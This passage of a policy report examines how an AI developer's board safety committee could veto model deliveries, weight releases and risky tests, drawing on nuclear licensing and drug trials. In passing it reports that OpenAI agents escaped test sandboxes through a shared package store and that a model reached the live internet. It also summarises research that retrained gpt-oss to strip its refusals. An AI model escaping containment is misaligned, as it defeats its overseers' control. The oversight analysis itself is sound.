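The October terms also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI counted models intended only for internal use or research among these methods. Microsoft may therefore have had rights to models that OpenAI never planned to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A veto over public releases might not stop OpenAI from sharing such a model with Microsoft.

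In notes on the announcement, Lockwood points out that OpenAI excluded model weights from "research" and then said Microsoft kept its rights to the excluded items. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft receives the files themselves or only a legal right to use the models. In practice, Microsoft was able to run an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, when it tested the model in India without the joint safety board's approval.

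Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms in April. Its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve its products through any cloud provider. The April announcement contains nothing about safety. Neither announcement mentions the joint safety board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or any approval before Microsoft receives a new model. The companies have not published the contract, which may require such approval.

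OpenAI probably decided, in effect, to hand its models over to Microsoft when it signed the licence. If OpenAI has already promised Microsoft each new model through 2032, a committee that objects to handing one over in 2028 may be asking OpenAI to break a contract. To keep its veto, the committee would have to approve such a licence before OpenAI signs it, or insist on a clause that lets OpenAI withhold a model on safety grounds.

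### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US National Laboratories, government research centres whose work includes nuclear weapons. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from three laboratories share.

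In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to Keating (2026) in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. By late August o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer in a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expected to use the machine to study subjects such as the ageing of plutonium.

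The weights may be safer there than at OpenAI, because a thief would have to defeat the security around nuclear secrets. But on the classified network, OpenAI probably can't monitor requests as it does for other customers, or switch the model off remotely. If OpenAI found a fault in o3, it would have to ask the government to stop using it.

The work also changed after delivery. OpenAI's January announcement described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. Keating reports that scientists first used the model for many kinds of research, and that Venado then moved to a secure network for weapons research in the hope that it would help maintain the American arsenal. Los Alamos says it had always planned this move. A committee reviewing such a delivery should therefore ask how the partner plans to use the model later, as well as in the first few months.

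OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with its security-cleared researchers. That is more than it has disclosed about Microsoft's licence, but the promise does not specify who can refuse a use.

| Announcement | What the partner gets | What it contains about safety | Approval by the board's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, January 2025 | An OpenAI reasoning model on Venado | Review of uses and consultations on safety | Not mentioned |
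| Los Alamos, August 2025 | o3 on a classified network | Past joint work on safety, but no conditions on use | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Rights to models and products through 2032 | Unspecified guardrails for models after AGI | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | The same rights, no longer exclusive | Nothing | Not mentioned |

The committee's power to halt a "release" might cover these transfers, but management could argue that a delivery under an existing agreement is not a public release. A written rule should name deliveries.

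### Cutting off Cursor

OpenAI has more control over partners that never receive a copy of the weights. In 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought Cursor, a program for writing code with AI models from several developers. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It would give Cursor no new models before then.

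OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because it believed Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also cited a greater responsibility to ensure that customers used Astra properly. It could withdraw because its contract let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. If OpenAI had given Cursor the weights, SpaceX would have acquired them along with the company, and OpenAI would have had to rely on a promise or a court to get them deleted.

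OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Cursor competes with OpenAI's Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon. The decision would end Cursor's own supply of OpenAI models, but IDC notes that developers could keep using supported models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. OpenAI could still block individual accounts.

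A committee that approves a delivery of weights could try to get some of the same control by contract:

- the partner must delete its copies if it changes owners, and must let inspectors check
- the partner needs the developer's consent to retrain the model or use it for a new purpose
- the partner must keep records of use and report serious incidents
- each more capable model needs a new approval.

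These terms would give a well-meaning partner clear instructions and the developer grounds to sue, but they would do little to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

### The two delays of gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2 when it developed gpt-oss, a model in two sizes. It first planned to release the weights in June 2025, but that month Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, saying the research team had achieved something unexpected that was worth the wait.

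In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time indefinitely, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later, as it does with hosted ones. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, a little over three weeks after the second postponement.

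Only that second delay was for safety, and there is no public evidence that the board's committee asked for it. It may be one of the two formal delays that Kolter, the committee's chair, mentioned in court, but he did not name the models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but that group is part of management.

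### Training a model to do harm

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it measures the model as released and a determined attacker would retrain it. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

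They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of chip time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own RL methods to approximate the worst that such an attacker could do. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it soon refused almost none of them while keeping its general ability.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it data from specialists, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the hardest, professional-level set for the final test and added five simulated computer networks for the model to attack.

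They compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, OpenAI's own hosted model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help a novice make a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well.

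In biology, the retrained model was good at written questions but still worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The hacking results were weaker. Retraining produced at most a slight improvement on the professional puzzles, and no version of gpt-oss matched o3. Every model failed on all five simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk being caught doing so on someone else's live system. Most failures came from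 general weaknesses such as giving up early or mismanaging time, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

### What the study could not settle

OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it was testing its own model, which it wanted to publish. SecureBio's involvement reduces this concern for biology, but no outside group ran comparable hacking tests. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that more elaborate tools might have drawn out more ability. They also had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws to train on.

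OpenAI did not retrain the rival models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, because an attacker could improve those models too. The study also measured only how far OpenAI could push its own model, not how dangerous an attacker could already make the best existing open model.

A committee should not accept moderate filtering of the training data as proof that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. OpenAI cut several sources of biological text roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, but the model's biology scores were still about what the researchers would have expected from o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had no such cut.

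Later uses of the weights are the hardest thing to test. If OpenAI learns of a better way to misuse a hosted model, it can change the safeguards, but people who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can combine it with whatever tools and training methods exist in 2028. The cost of an attack may also fall. If the price of the necessary computing halves each year, retraining that costs $4 million today will cost $500,000 in three years. A model just below a threshold at publication may therefore later cross it.

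### Is publication the clearest case for a veto?

Much about the gpt-oss case supports letting a safety veto cover the publication of model weights. A developer finishes the model before publishing it and chooses the date, so directors have something definite to judge. Its researchers can also test the model by attacking it before release, as OpenAI's did. Most importantly, published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a company whose directors wrongly refuse can publish the next month and keep selling hosted access in the meantime.

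Refusing to release a model's weights denies people the benefits of open models. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere. Outside researchers can study the model's internal workings and test new safeguards, which a hosted service usually doesn't allow. Users also don't depend on the developer for continued access. Nobody could have cut Cursor off from a model whose weights it already had and was free to use. After the LLaMA leak, the engineer Shawn Presser told reporters that he expected unrestricted release to do more good than harm.

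These benefits are large for a model that can do little damage, and they are a good reason not to ban publication in general. They are a weaker argument for publishing a model near the High threshold, because most hospitals and businesses could use a less capable open model instead. Safety researchers might need the more capable one, but a developer could give a small number of them supervised access.

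Rivals may also make a refusal pointless by releasing open models with similar abilities. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. If open models are also about four months behind in hacking, they would have reached High around June 2026 and would reach Critical around January 2027. A refusal by OpenAI's committee would then keep an ability from the public for only months.

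That is only a rough guide, because the lag in hacking or biology may differ from the lag in general ability. A rival may also decide not to publish its best model. But even a reliable four months would be useful, because companies with early access to a powerful model can use the time to repair their software, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos.

As with fine-tuning, a refusal does little if an equally dangerous open model already exists. OpenAI's evidence suggests this was roughly true of gpt-oss, but publishing Astra would close the four-month gap in a day. A committee should therefore ask for a comparison between the model and the best open models, after all of them have been retrained to do harm.

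A relative test alone would be a mistake, though. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer could fairly call its own step small, but after ten releases the public would have a model that scores 40 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They say that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that developers will probably need new methods, such as ways to make a model resist harmful retraining.

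A committee could combine the two tests. Management could publish a model that stays well below High after malicious fine-tuning and adds little to what existing open models can do, as long as the directors get the results in advance. Any other publication would need the committee's consent. If the committee refuses because a model is too far ahead of existing open models, it could set a date to reconsider, perhaps four months later. By then rivals may have published something as capable, and the refusal would no longer protect many people. Publishing a model that reaches High would need a stronger argument, because a second dangerous model could still do harm even if a rival had already published one.

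## Nuclear power: permission to build, to load fuel and to operate

AI developers have little experience of outside vetoes, but nuclear regulators have been able to block projects at successive stages since the 1950s. In the United States, a company needs federal permission before building a commercial power reactor and again before starting it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an agency led by five commissioners, usually makes these decisions.

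The main hazard begins at a definite moment. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Engineers use k for the average number of neutrons from one split that go on to cause another. If a reactor starts with N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is roughly:

N = N₀ × kⁿ

After 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons become about 366 if k is 0.99 and about 2,700 if k is 1.01. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is called "critical", which is its normal operating state.

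Workers can handle fresh uranium fuel with fairly simple precautions. Once the fuel has sustained a chain reaction at power, it contains intensely radioactive material that keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and the operator cannot return the fuel to its original state.

### The older route: build first, then ask to operate

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two-step process that every American plant running in 2020 had followed. The company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a report on the proposed design, the site and possible accidents. NRC staff review the application, an independent committee of reactor experts advises the commissioners, and a licensing board holds a public hearing.

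During construction, the company completes the design and applies for an operating licence. NRC staff and the expert committee review the plant again, but the NRC holds another hearing only if somebody affected asks for one.

The regulator therefore makes its last decision when it can examine a finished plant, but the company may have spent billions before learning that it cannot operate the plant.

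### Shoreham: a refusal after the money was spent

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) ordered the Shoreham plant, on Long Island, New York, in 1967 and built it between 1973 and 1984. LIPA, the public authority that later took over the plant, puts the original estimate at $65 million and the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) reports LILCO's explanations for the overrun, which were that regulations changed so often that workers tore out equipment they had already installed, and that interest on loans made up more than a third of the cost. Davis is strongly pro-nuclear and LILCO had an interest in blaming others, but both problems affected many plants of the period.

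Shoreham closed because of an objection about Long Island's roads. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal rules required emergency plans for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not evacuate residents safely. State and county officials refused to approve a plan, and the NRC would not license full operation without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

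The NRC did let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power. Opponents asked a federal court to halt the tests until the evacuation question was settled, but the court refused in July 1985 (ELR, *Cuomo v. NRC*, 1985). The reactor ran on and off until June 1987. The NRC calculated that this used the fuel about as much as two days at full power would have.

The NRC later dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part in planning. Its licensing board accepted LILCO's argument that officials would cooperate in a real accident, whatever they said beforehand (Los Angeles Times, *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*). LILCO agreed with the state on 28 February 1989 never to operate the plant, but the commissioners voted 4 to 0 for a full-power licence 51 days later (Los Angeles Times, *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*).

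The NRC eventually gave its approval, but the state and county held the effective veto, and they used it when refusal meant scrapping a finished plant. The money already spent may also have put pressure on the NRC, which relaxed the rule blocking approval after LILCO had finished building.

An earlier review might not have saved the money. Long Island's geography was known in 1967, but the NRC did not yet require the plan that made it decisive. The low-power tests would have been easier to avoid. They were run while it was still uncertain whether the reactor would receive permission to open, and they made the plant radioactive, so its new owner had to pay to dismantle it as a nuclear facility. Davis gives the cost as $181.5 million. Lochbaum (2012), who writes as a critic of the industry, cites an estimate of nearly $1 billion in *Fission Stories #74*.

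### The 1989 route: settle the questions early

On 18 April 1989, two days before the Shoreham vote, the NRC created an alternative licensing route. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says the NRC was responding to companies' fear of losing their investment at the operating stage. The full route has four steps.

1. An early site permit settles whether a place is suitable, including its geology, environment and emergency planning. The company need not have chosen a reactor. The permit lasts 10 to 20 years and the NRC can renew it.
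2. A design certification approves a standard reactor for use at many sites. It lasts 15 years.
3. A combined licence permits construction and, on conditions, operation. It lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out, and the results the NRC will accept.
4. Before anyone loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant has met every one of those criteria.

When the NRC considers the combined licence, it does not reopen questions it settled in the first two steps. It can change a certified design only if the design broke the rules in force when the NRC certified it, or if public safety requires the change. At the last step, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion.

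The final check is narrower than the old operating licence because the NRC mainly checks whether the company built what it promised. This resembles a standing condition more than a new vote. If a test fails, the company can repair the fault and test again. LILCO could not do the same at Shoreham, where the shape of Long Island made evacuation difficult.

Vogtle 3, a large reactor in Georgia, was the first to reach the final check by this route. The NRC had approved the site in 2009 and the final version of the design in late 2011.

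| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2012 | The NRC issues the combined licence | – |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC finds that the plant meets all criteria | About ten and a half years |
| 14 October 2022 | Workers start loading fuel | 72 days |
| 6 March 2023 | The reactor first becomes critical | 143 days |
| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation begins | 147 days |

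The company had to satisfy 398 sets of criteria and reported the last of them complete on 29 July 2022, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. The NRC needed only five more days to approve operation because its inspectors had been checking the work throughout construction. The NRC (2022) said it had independently verified that the company built the plant properly.

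Despite early approval, the project was years late by January 2022, and the estimated cost of Vogtle 3 and its twin, Vogtle 4, had reached $32 billion to $34 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources. The 1989 route reduced the risk that the regulator would refuse a finished plant, but it could not prevent poor planning or construction. Vogtle also doesn't show how the NRC would act if an expensive plant failed an important criterion and the failure was hard to fix.

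### Rising power and hold points

Once an operator with permission to load fuel has done so, engineers bring the reactor to criticality and measure it while it produces almost no heat. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) describes these low-power tests as necessary to confirm the core's safety assumptions. The operator then raises power in steps, commonly to about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and compares the plant's behaviour with predictions at each level.

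Britain's nuclear regulator also sets hold points throughout construction. For example, the builder of Hinkley Point C needed the regulator's consent before pouring the first concrete important to nuclear safety, and received it in 2017.

American regulators have used a similar method when plants increase their power. In 2006 the Vermont Yankee plant raised its maximum output by 20 percent. Its licence required it to pause at set power levels, send vibration measurements to the NRC and allow a few days for review. At about 105 percent of the old maximum, the measurements exceeded a preset limit, and the plant stayed at that power while engineers analysed them.

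This kind of hold point would suit a board safety committee, since the directors would know in advance where the work would stop and what measurements they would receive. At Vermont Yankee, the operator also lost little by waiting, because the plant kept producing electricity at the lower power level.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to propose revised rules within nine months and complete them within 18, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. Several of the changes let companies start earlier. One optional set of rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. It is less tied to conventional reactor designs and lets developers complete licensing in stages.

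In July the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader revision. A company could start some construction as soon as the NRC accepted its application for review. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that this early construction could include only parts with little bearing on safety. Early site permits would no longer expire.

Other changes reduce outside scrutiny:

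- The NRC set deadlines for contested hearings in cases it announces from 3 December 2026. They do not apply to hearings on first operation under a combined licence, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- A November rule limits the expert committee to reviews the law requires and to novel or noteworthy safety issues. It takes effect in February unless the NRC receives significant objections, The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports.
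- The House of Representatives passed a bill to drop certain licence hearings that no affected party requests, according to Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*.

The NRC also decided in October that commercial applicants could reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had authorised. Critics feared that this would weaken independent review, partly because some of the evidence may be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. But its power to review is less useful if few people are left who can do the work, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell saying that the agency was losing its most experienced people.

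The Energy Department's own programme for test reactors has moved fastest. It chose its first projects in August 2025, and the first of them became critical on 4 June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account. These reactors do not need an NRC licence, but their developers pass through five stages, which end with a review of whether the reactor is ready to start. The department was less independent than a regulator should be, because it was trying to meet a presidential goal of three critical reactors by 4 July, but it still kept this check just before start-up.

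The change most relevant to AI concerns microreactors, which a factory could load with fuel and ship by road. The NRC had historically treated loading fuel as the start of operation, so a microreactor fuelled at the factory would have counted as operating while in transit. In June 2025 the commissioners decided that a fuelled microreactor with features that prevent a chain reaction begins operating only when somebody removes those features, according to the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2025). They recognised that loading fuel had mattered because it normally removed the last barrier to a chain reaction.

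### Where to put the vetoes

Shoreham and the 1989 route suggest that a regulator should settle questions about the plan before the company spends most of the money. It should also keep a separate veto just before the hazard appears, because construction can go wrong and some faults show only in the finished plant. A late veto is based on better evidence than an early one, which relies on predictions, but it costs the company more money. A regulator that uses both can concentrate its later review on what has changed or failed.

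A board committee could likewise settle an AI developer's security, monitoring and stopping rules before the company commits its chips to a training run. Then, shortly before the dangerous step, it could check that those rules work.

Shoreham also shows the problem with promising never to reopen a question. The evacuation rule followed an accident that nobody foresaw when LILCO ordered the plant. Similarly, OpenAI learned in 2026 that its agents could use a shared package store to escape from a test. A committee should therefore reopen an approval when new evidence undermines it, but not merely because a director has second thoughts.

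### Which AI step resembles loading fuel?

The argument for comparing training to loading fuel is that no model exists until the company trains one. A model in reinforcement learning may also be using tools already, like the OpenAI model that reached the live internet in September. Pretraining is a weaker match because it produces a file that does nothing until somebody runs it. It is closer to manufacturing fuel, which also requires guards and a licence.

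Internal deployment is often the first time a company deliberately connects a model to live code, confidential data and other systems. It may also start something like a chain reaction, if each model helps researchers build a better one faster. Christiano fears runaway progress of this kind. But nobody has a reliable equivalent of k for AI research, so a company might not know it was approaching the point where progress sustained itself.

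Release exposes the most people to a model, and publishing weights is irreversible. But releasing a hosted model looks more like connecting a power plant to the grid. Vogtle 3 first sent electricity to customers on 1 April 2023, almost four weeks after its reactor first sustained a chain reaction, so the nuclear hazard was present before the connection. The comparison fails for misuse, because people who download a model's weights gain control of the model, whereas electricity customers do not gain control of the reactor.

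One way to choose between these steps, based on the microreactor decision, is to identify the last barrier and who removes it. For an AI agent, the barriers include an isolated computer, a blocked internet connection and read-only access to files. Internal deployment is the closest match to loading fuel because the company removes some of these barriers on purpose. A training run or test that gives a model live access would also count, whatever the company calls it.

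Barriers can also fail without anyone removing them. In a draft, the NRC (2024) relied on two independent physical mechanisms to keep a fuelled reactor from starting. In July, by contrast, all of OpenAI's sandboxes had the same weakness, a shared package store. A committee could ask for two barriers that do not share a weakness before it approves a risky test. This is harder to arrange in software, where one unknown flaw may affect several systems.

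### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do before they start it. They predict when it will become critical, and a large difference between prediction and measurement is a warning. AI developers have no comparably reliable forecasts of a model's dangerous abilities. The NRC could write Vogtle's acceptance criteria a decade before the final check, but an AI committee that tried this would probably leave out the most important fault.

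Reactor designs also change slowly. At its autumn 2026 pace, Anthropic would release more than a hundred new models during the 15-year term of a design certificate. Seven new microreactor designs went critical in 2026, so the nuclear industry can move faster than it did at Vogtle. But a finished reactor does not get a new core design every few weeks, the way a hosted model may get new weights.

The NRC also has powers that no board committee has. Its inspectors work at the plants, while OpenAI's committee relies mostly on what the company tells it. Running a commercial reactor without a licence is illegal. Nuclear fuel is easier to control than model weights because it is heavy, few companies make it, and inspectors can count it.

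These differences weaken the case for copying the NRC's forms and timetables, but not the case for a check before the hazard arises. That check is more important when forecasts are poor. A developer that cannot calculate what a model will do has more reason to expand the model's permissions in steps, as a reactor operator raises power.

### Proposals to license AI like reactors

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. A week later, he and two other OpenAI leaders suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the most capable AI projects, audit them and restrict their deployment. The IAEA mainly checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does not license power plants, which is the job of national regulators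 such as the NRC, so the body OpenAI's leaders suggested would be stronger than the IAEA.

Others proposed regulating AI domestically. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed safety standards for developing and deploying frontier models, a duty to report to the government, and enforcement that might include licences. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. Amodei's plan of November 2026 is structured more like reactor licensing, because regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release separately.

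Critics doubt that governments can control AI in this way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that because training gets cheaper, licensing would only briefly limit who has powerful models. They also warned that licensing would leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in a widely used model would affect more people. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) to regulating the development of a general-purpose tool instead of its harmful uses. He feared that limiting access to powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

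The argument about cost is strong against a permanent ban on some ability. It is weaker against licences for the most expensive training runs, because few companies can afford such runs, and even a short delay gives others time to repair their software. Howard's alternative works best when a person misuses a model. It would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customer.

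The concern about concentration is harder to answer because large companies can pay for lawyers and years of paperwork more easily than small ones, and the companies asking for AI licences are among the largest. A veto inside one developer's board avoids that problem because it doesn't burden competitors, but it also doesn't restrain them.

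## Drug approval: permission to test on people, to widen the test and to sell

Drug researchers cannot predict a new drug's effects as reliably as engineers can predict a reactor's behaviour, because animal tests often fail to show how a drug will affect people. Somebody has to take the drug before anyone knows whether it is safe. The United States therefore lets a company test a drug on a few people first and on more as the evidence improves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, can stop the process at any stage.

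### Thirty days to object

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must file an investigational new drug application, which includes the results of animal tests and a plan for each human study. The rules are in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, part of the government's online copy of its regulations. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application if the FDA has not objected. However, certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent needs the FDA's written authorisation.

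The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. It can do this if people would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers are unqualified, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. In later phases it can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its aims. An official can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. During a hold, nobody new may start the drug, and patients already taking it should normally stop.

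Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply. Even if the reply is late, the trial cannot resume until the FDA gives permission. This is stricter than the rule for first starting a trial, which can go ahead if the FDA does not respond.

A board safety committee could adopt both rules. A slow committee then could not hold up a training run indefinitely, but management would need the committee's explicit approval to resume after an incident. The first rule is riskier with part-time directors than with the FDA's full-time reviewers, because leaving a long document unread for a month would count as approval.

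The regulations also forbid sponsors from test-marketing an unapproved drug. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have avoided a board review of ChatGPT in 2022 by calling it a research preview.

### TGN1412: six volunteers in an hour

On 13 March 2006, a research unit in London gave people the first doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. All six given the drug had life-threatening reactions, and the British regulator suspended the trial, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. The men survived, but *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody research, reports that some had permanent injuries.

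The regulator and a local ethics committee had approved the trial. The dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, but the antibody acted far more strongly on human immune cells than on monkey cells.

Giving the doses so close together made the accident much worse. Staff treated the eight men about ten minutes apart, so the last received his infusion about 70 minutes after the first. The reaction took roughly an hour to appear, so staff had dosed nearly everyone by the time the first man was visibly ill. If they had waited a day after the first man received the drug, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six.

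A government-appointed expert group published its report that December, according to the Royal Statistical Society (2007). One of its 22 recommendations was that regulators should get advice from independent experts before approving high-risk trials, as Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial catastrophe lends impetus reform* reports. The group also wanted better sharing of information about harmful reactions in unpublished trials. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in people. European guidance now favours giving the drug to one person first and waiting long enough to see a reaction before treating the others. For high-risk drugs, it also bases the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, as well as on what animals can tolerate.

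These changes did not prevent the death of a volunteer in an early trial in Rennes, France, in 2016. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, he entered hospital with neurological symptoms. Staff gave the other five volunteers in his group another dose the next morning, and he died a week after entering hospital. A revised guideline, which took effect in February 2018, covers trials that combine several early stages in one plan, according to a report on *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*.

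An AI developer can stagger a risky test in the same way, by starting one group of agents and reading their logs before launching more. In July 2026 OpenAI launched additional groups about two days after earlier agents had regained internet access. A committee could require a waiting period between groups without predicting what the agents would do, but a short wait would miss faults that appear only after days of work.

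### How many drugs get through

Human testing usually has three phases. The table shows the normal size of each phase under the FDA's rules. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline that covers 2014 to 2023. The last column applies these rates to 1,000 candidate drugs that enter phase 1.

| Stage | People exposed | Main purpose | Share that succeed | Remaining from 1,000 |
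|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | Find side effects as the dose rises and learn how the body handles the drug | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug works against the disease | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh the benefits against the risks | 55.0% | 73 |
| FDA review | No new trial | Decide whether the sponsor may sell the drug | 91.8% | 67 |

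These figures are probably still a fair guide, because Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry did not change in the latest yearly count. But they are less precise than they look, partly because Chancellor counts a drug separately for each disease it might treat. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, also warn that databases curated by the industry may be unrepresentative. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, find biases in the usual way of calculating phase-to-phase success rates.

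Sponsors themselves abandon many of the drugs that drop out, because the drugs do not work well enough or would not sell. The phase 1 success rate fell from more than 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23, partly because sponsors now look for signs of effectiveness sooner and stop weak candidates before the expensive later trials.

The FDA's veto matters even though only about one application in twelve fails at the final stage. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, point out that a company does more testing than it otherwise would because the regulator is likely to demand stronger evidence than the company's own managers would. The company also wants to keep the regulator's trust, since it will need approval for its next drug. By the same reasoning, the fact that OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested only two delays does not show that it has little influence.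 But the FDA's influence depends on companies believing that it will refuse a weak application, and outsiders know much less about what OpenAI's managers expect from their committee.

A sponsor can cover more than one phase in a single application, so the FDA does not necessarily give new permission before each one. The agency receives new study plans and safety reports as the work proceeds, and it can impose a hold at any time. The sponsor must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within seven days if it suspects the drug was the cause.

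Giving a few employees limited access to a new AI model is similar to phase 1, but clinical development of drugs took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). A model would be obsolete long before a test of that length ended. A committee can copy the order of the phases, but it will usually have weeks for each one.

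### Who sees the results first

Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor. Typically, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, and the sponsor's managers do not see the results for each group until the trial ends. The committee sees those results at points fixed in advance. It can recommend stopping because the drug is harmful, because the benefit is already clear, or because the trial has almost no chance of succeeding.

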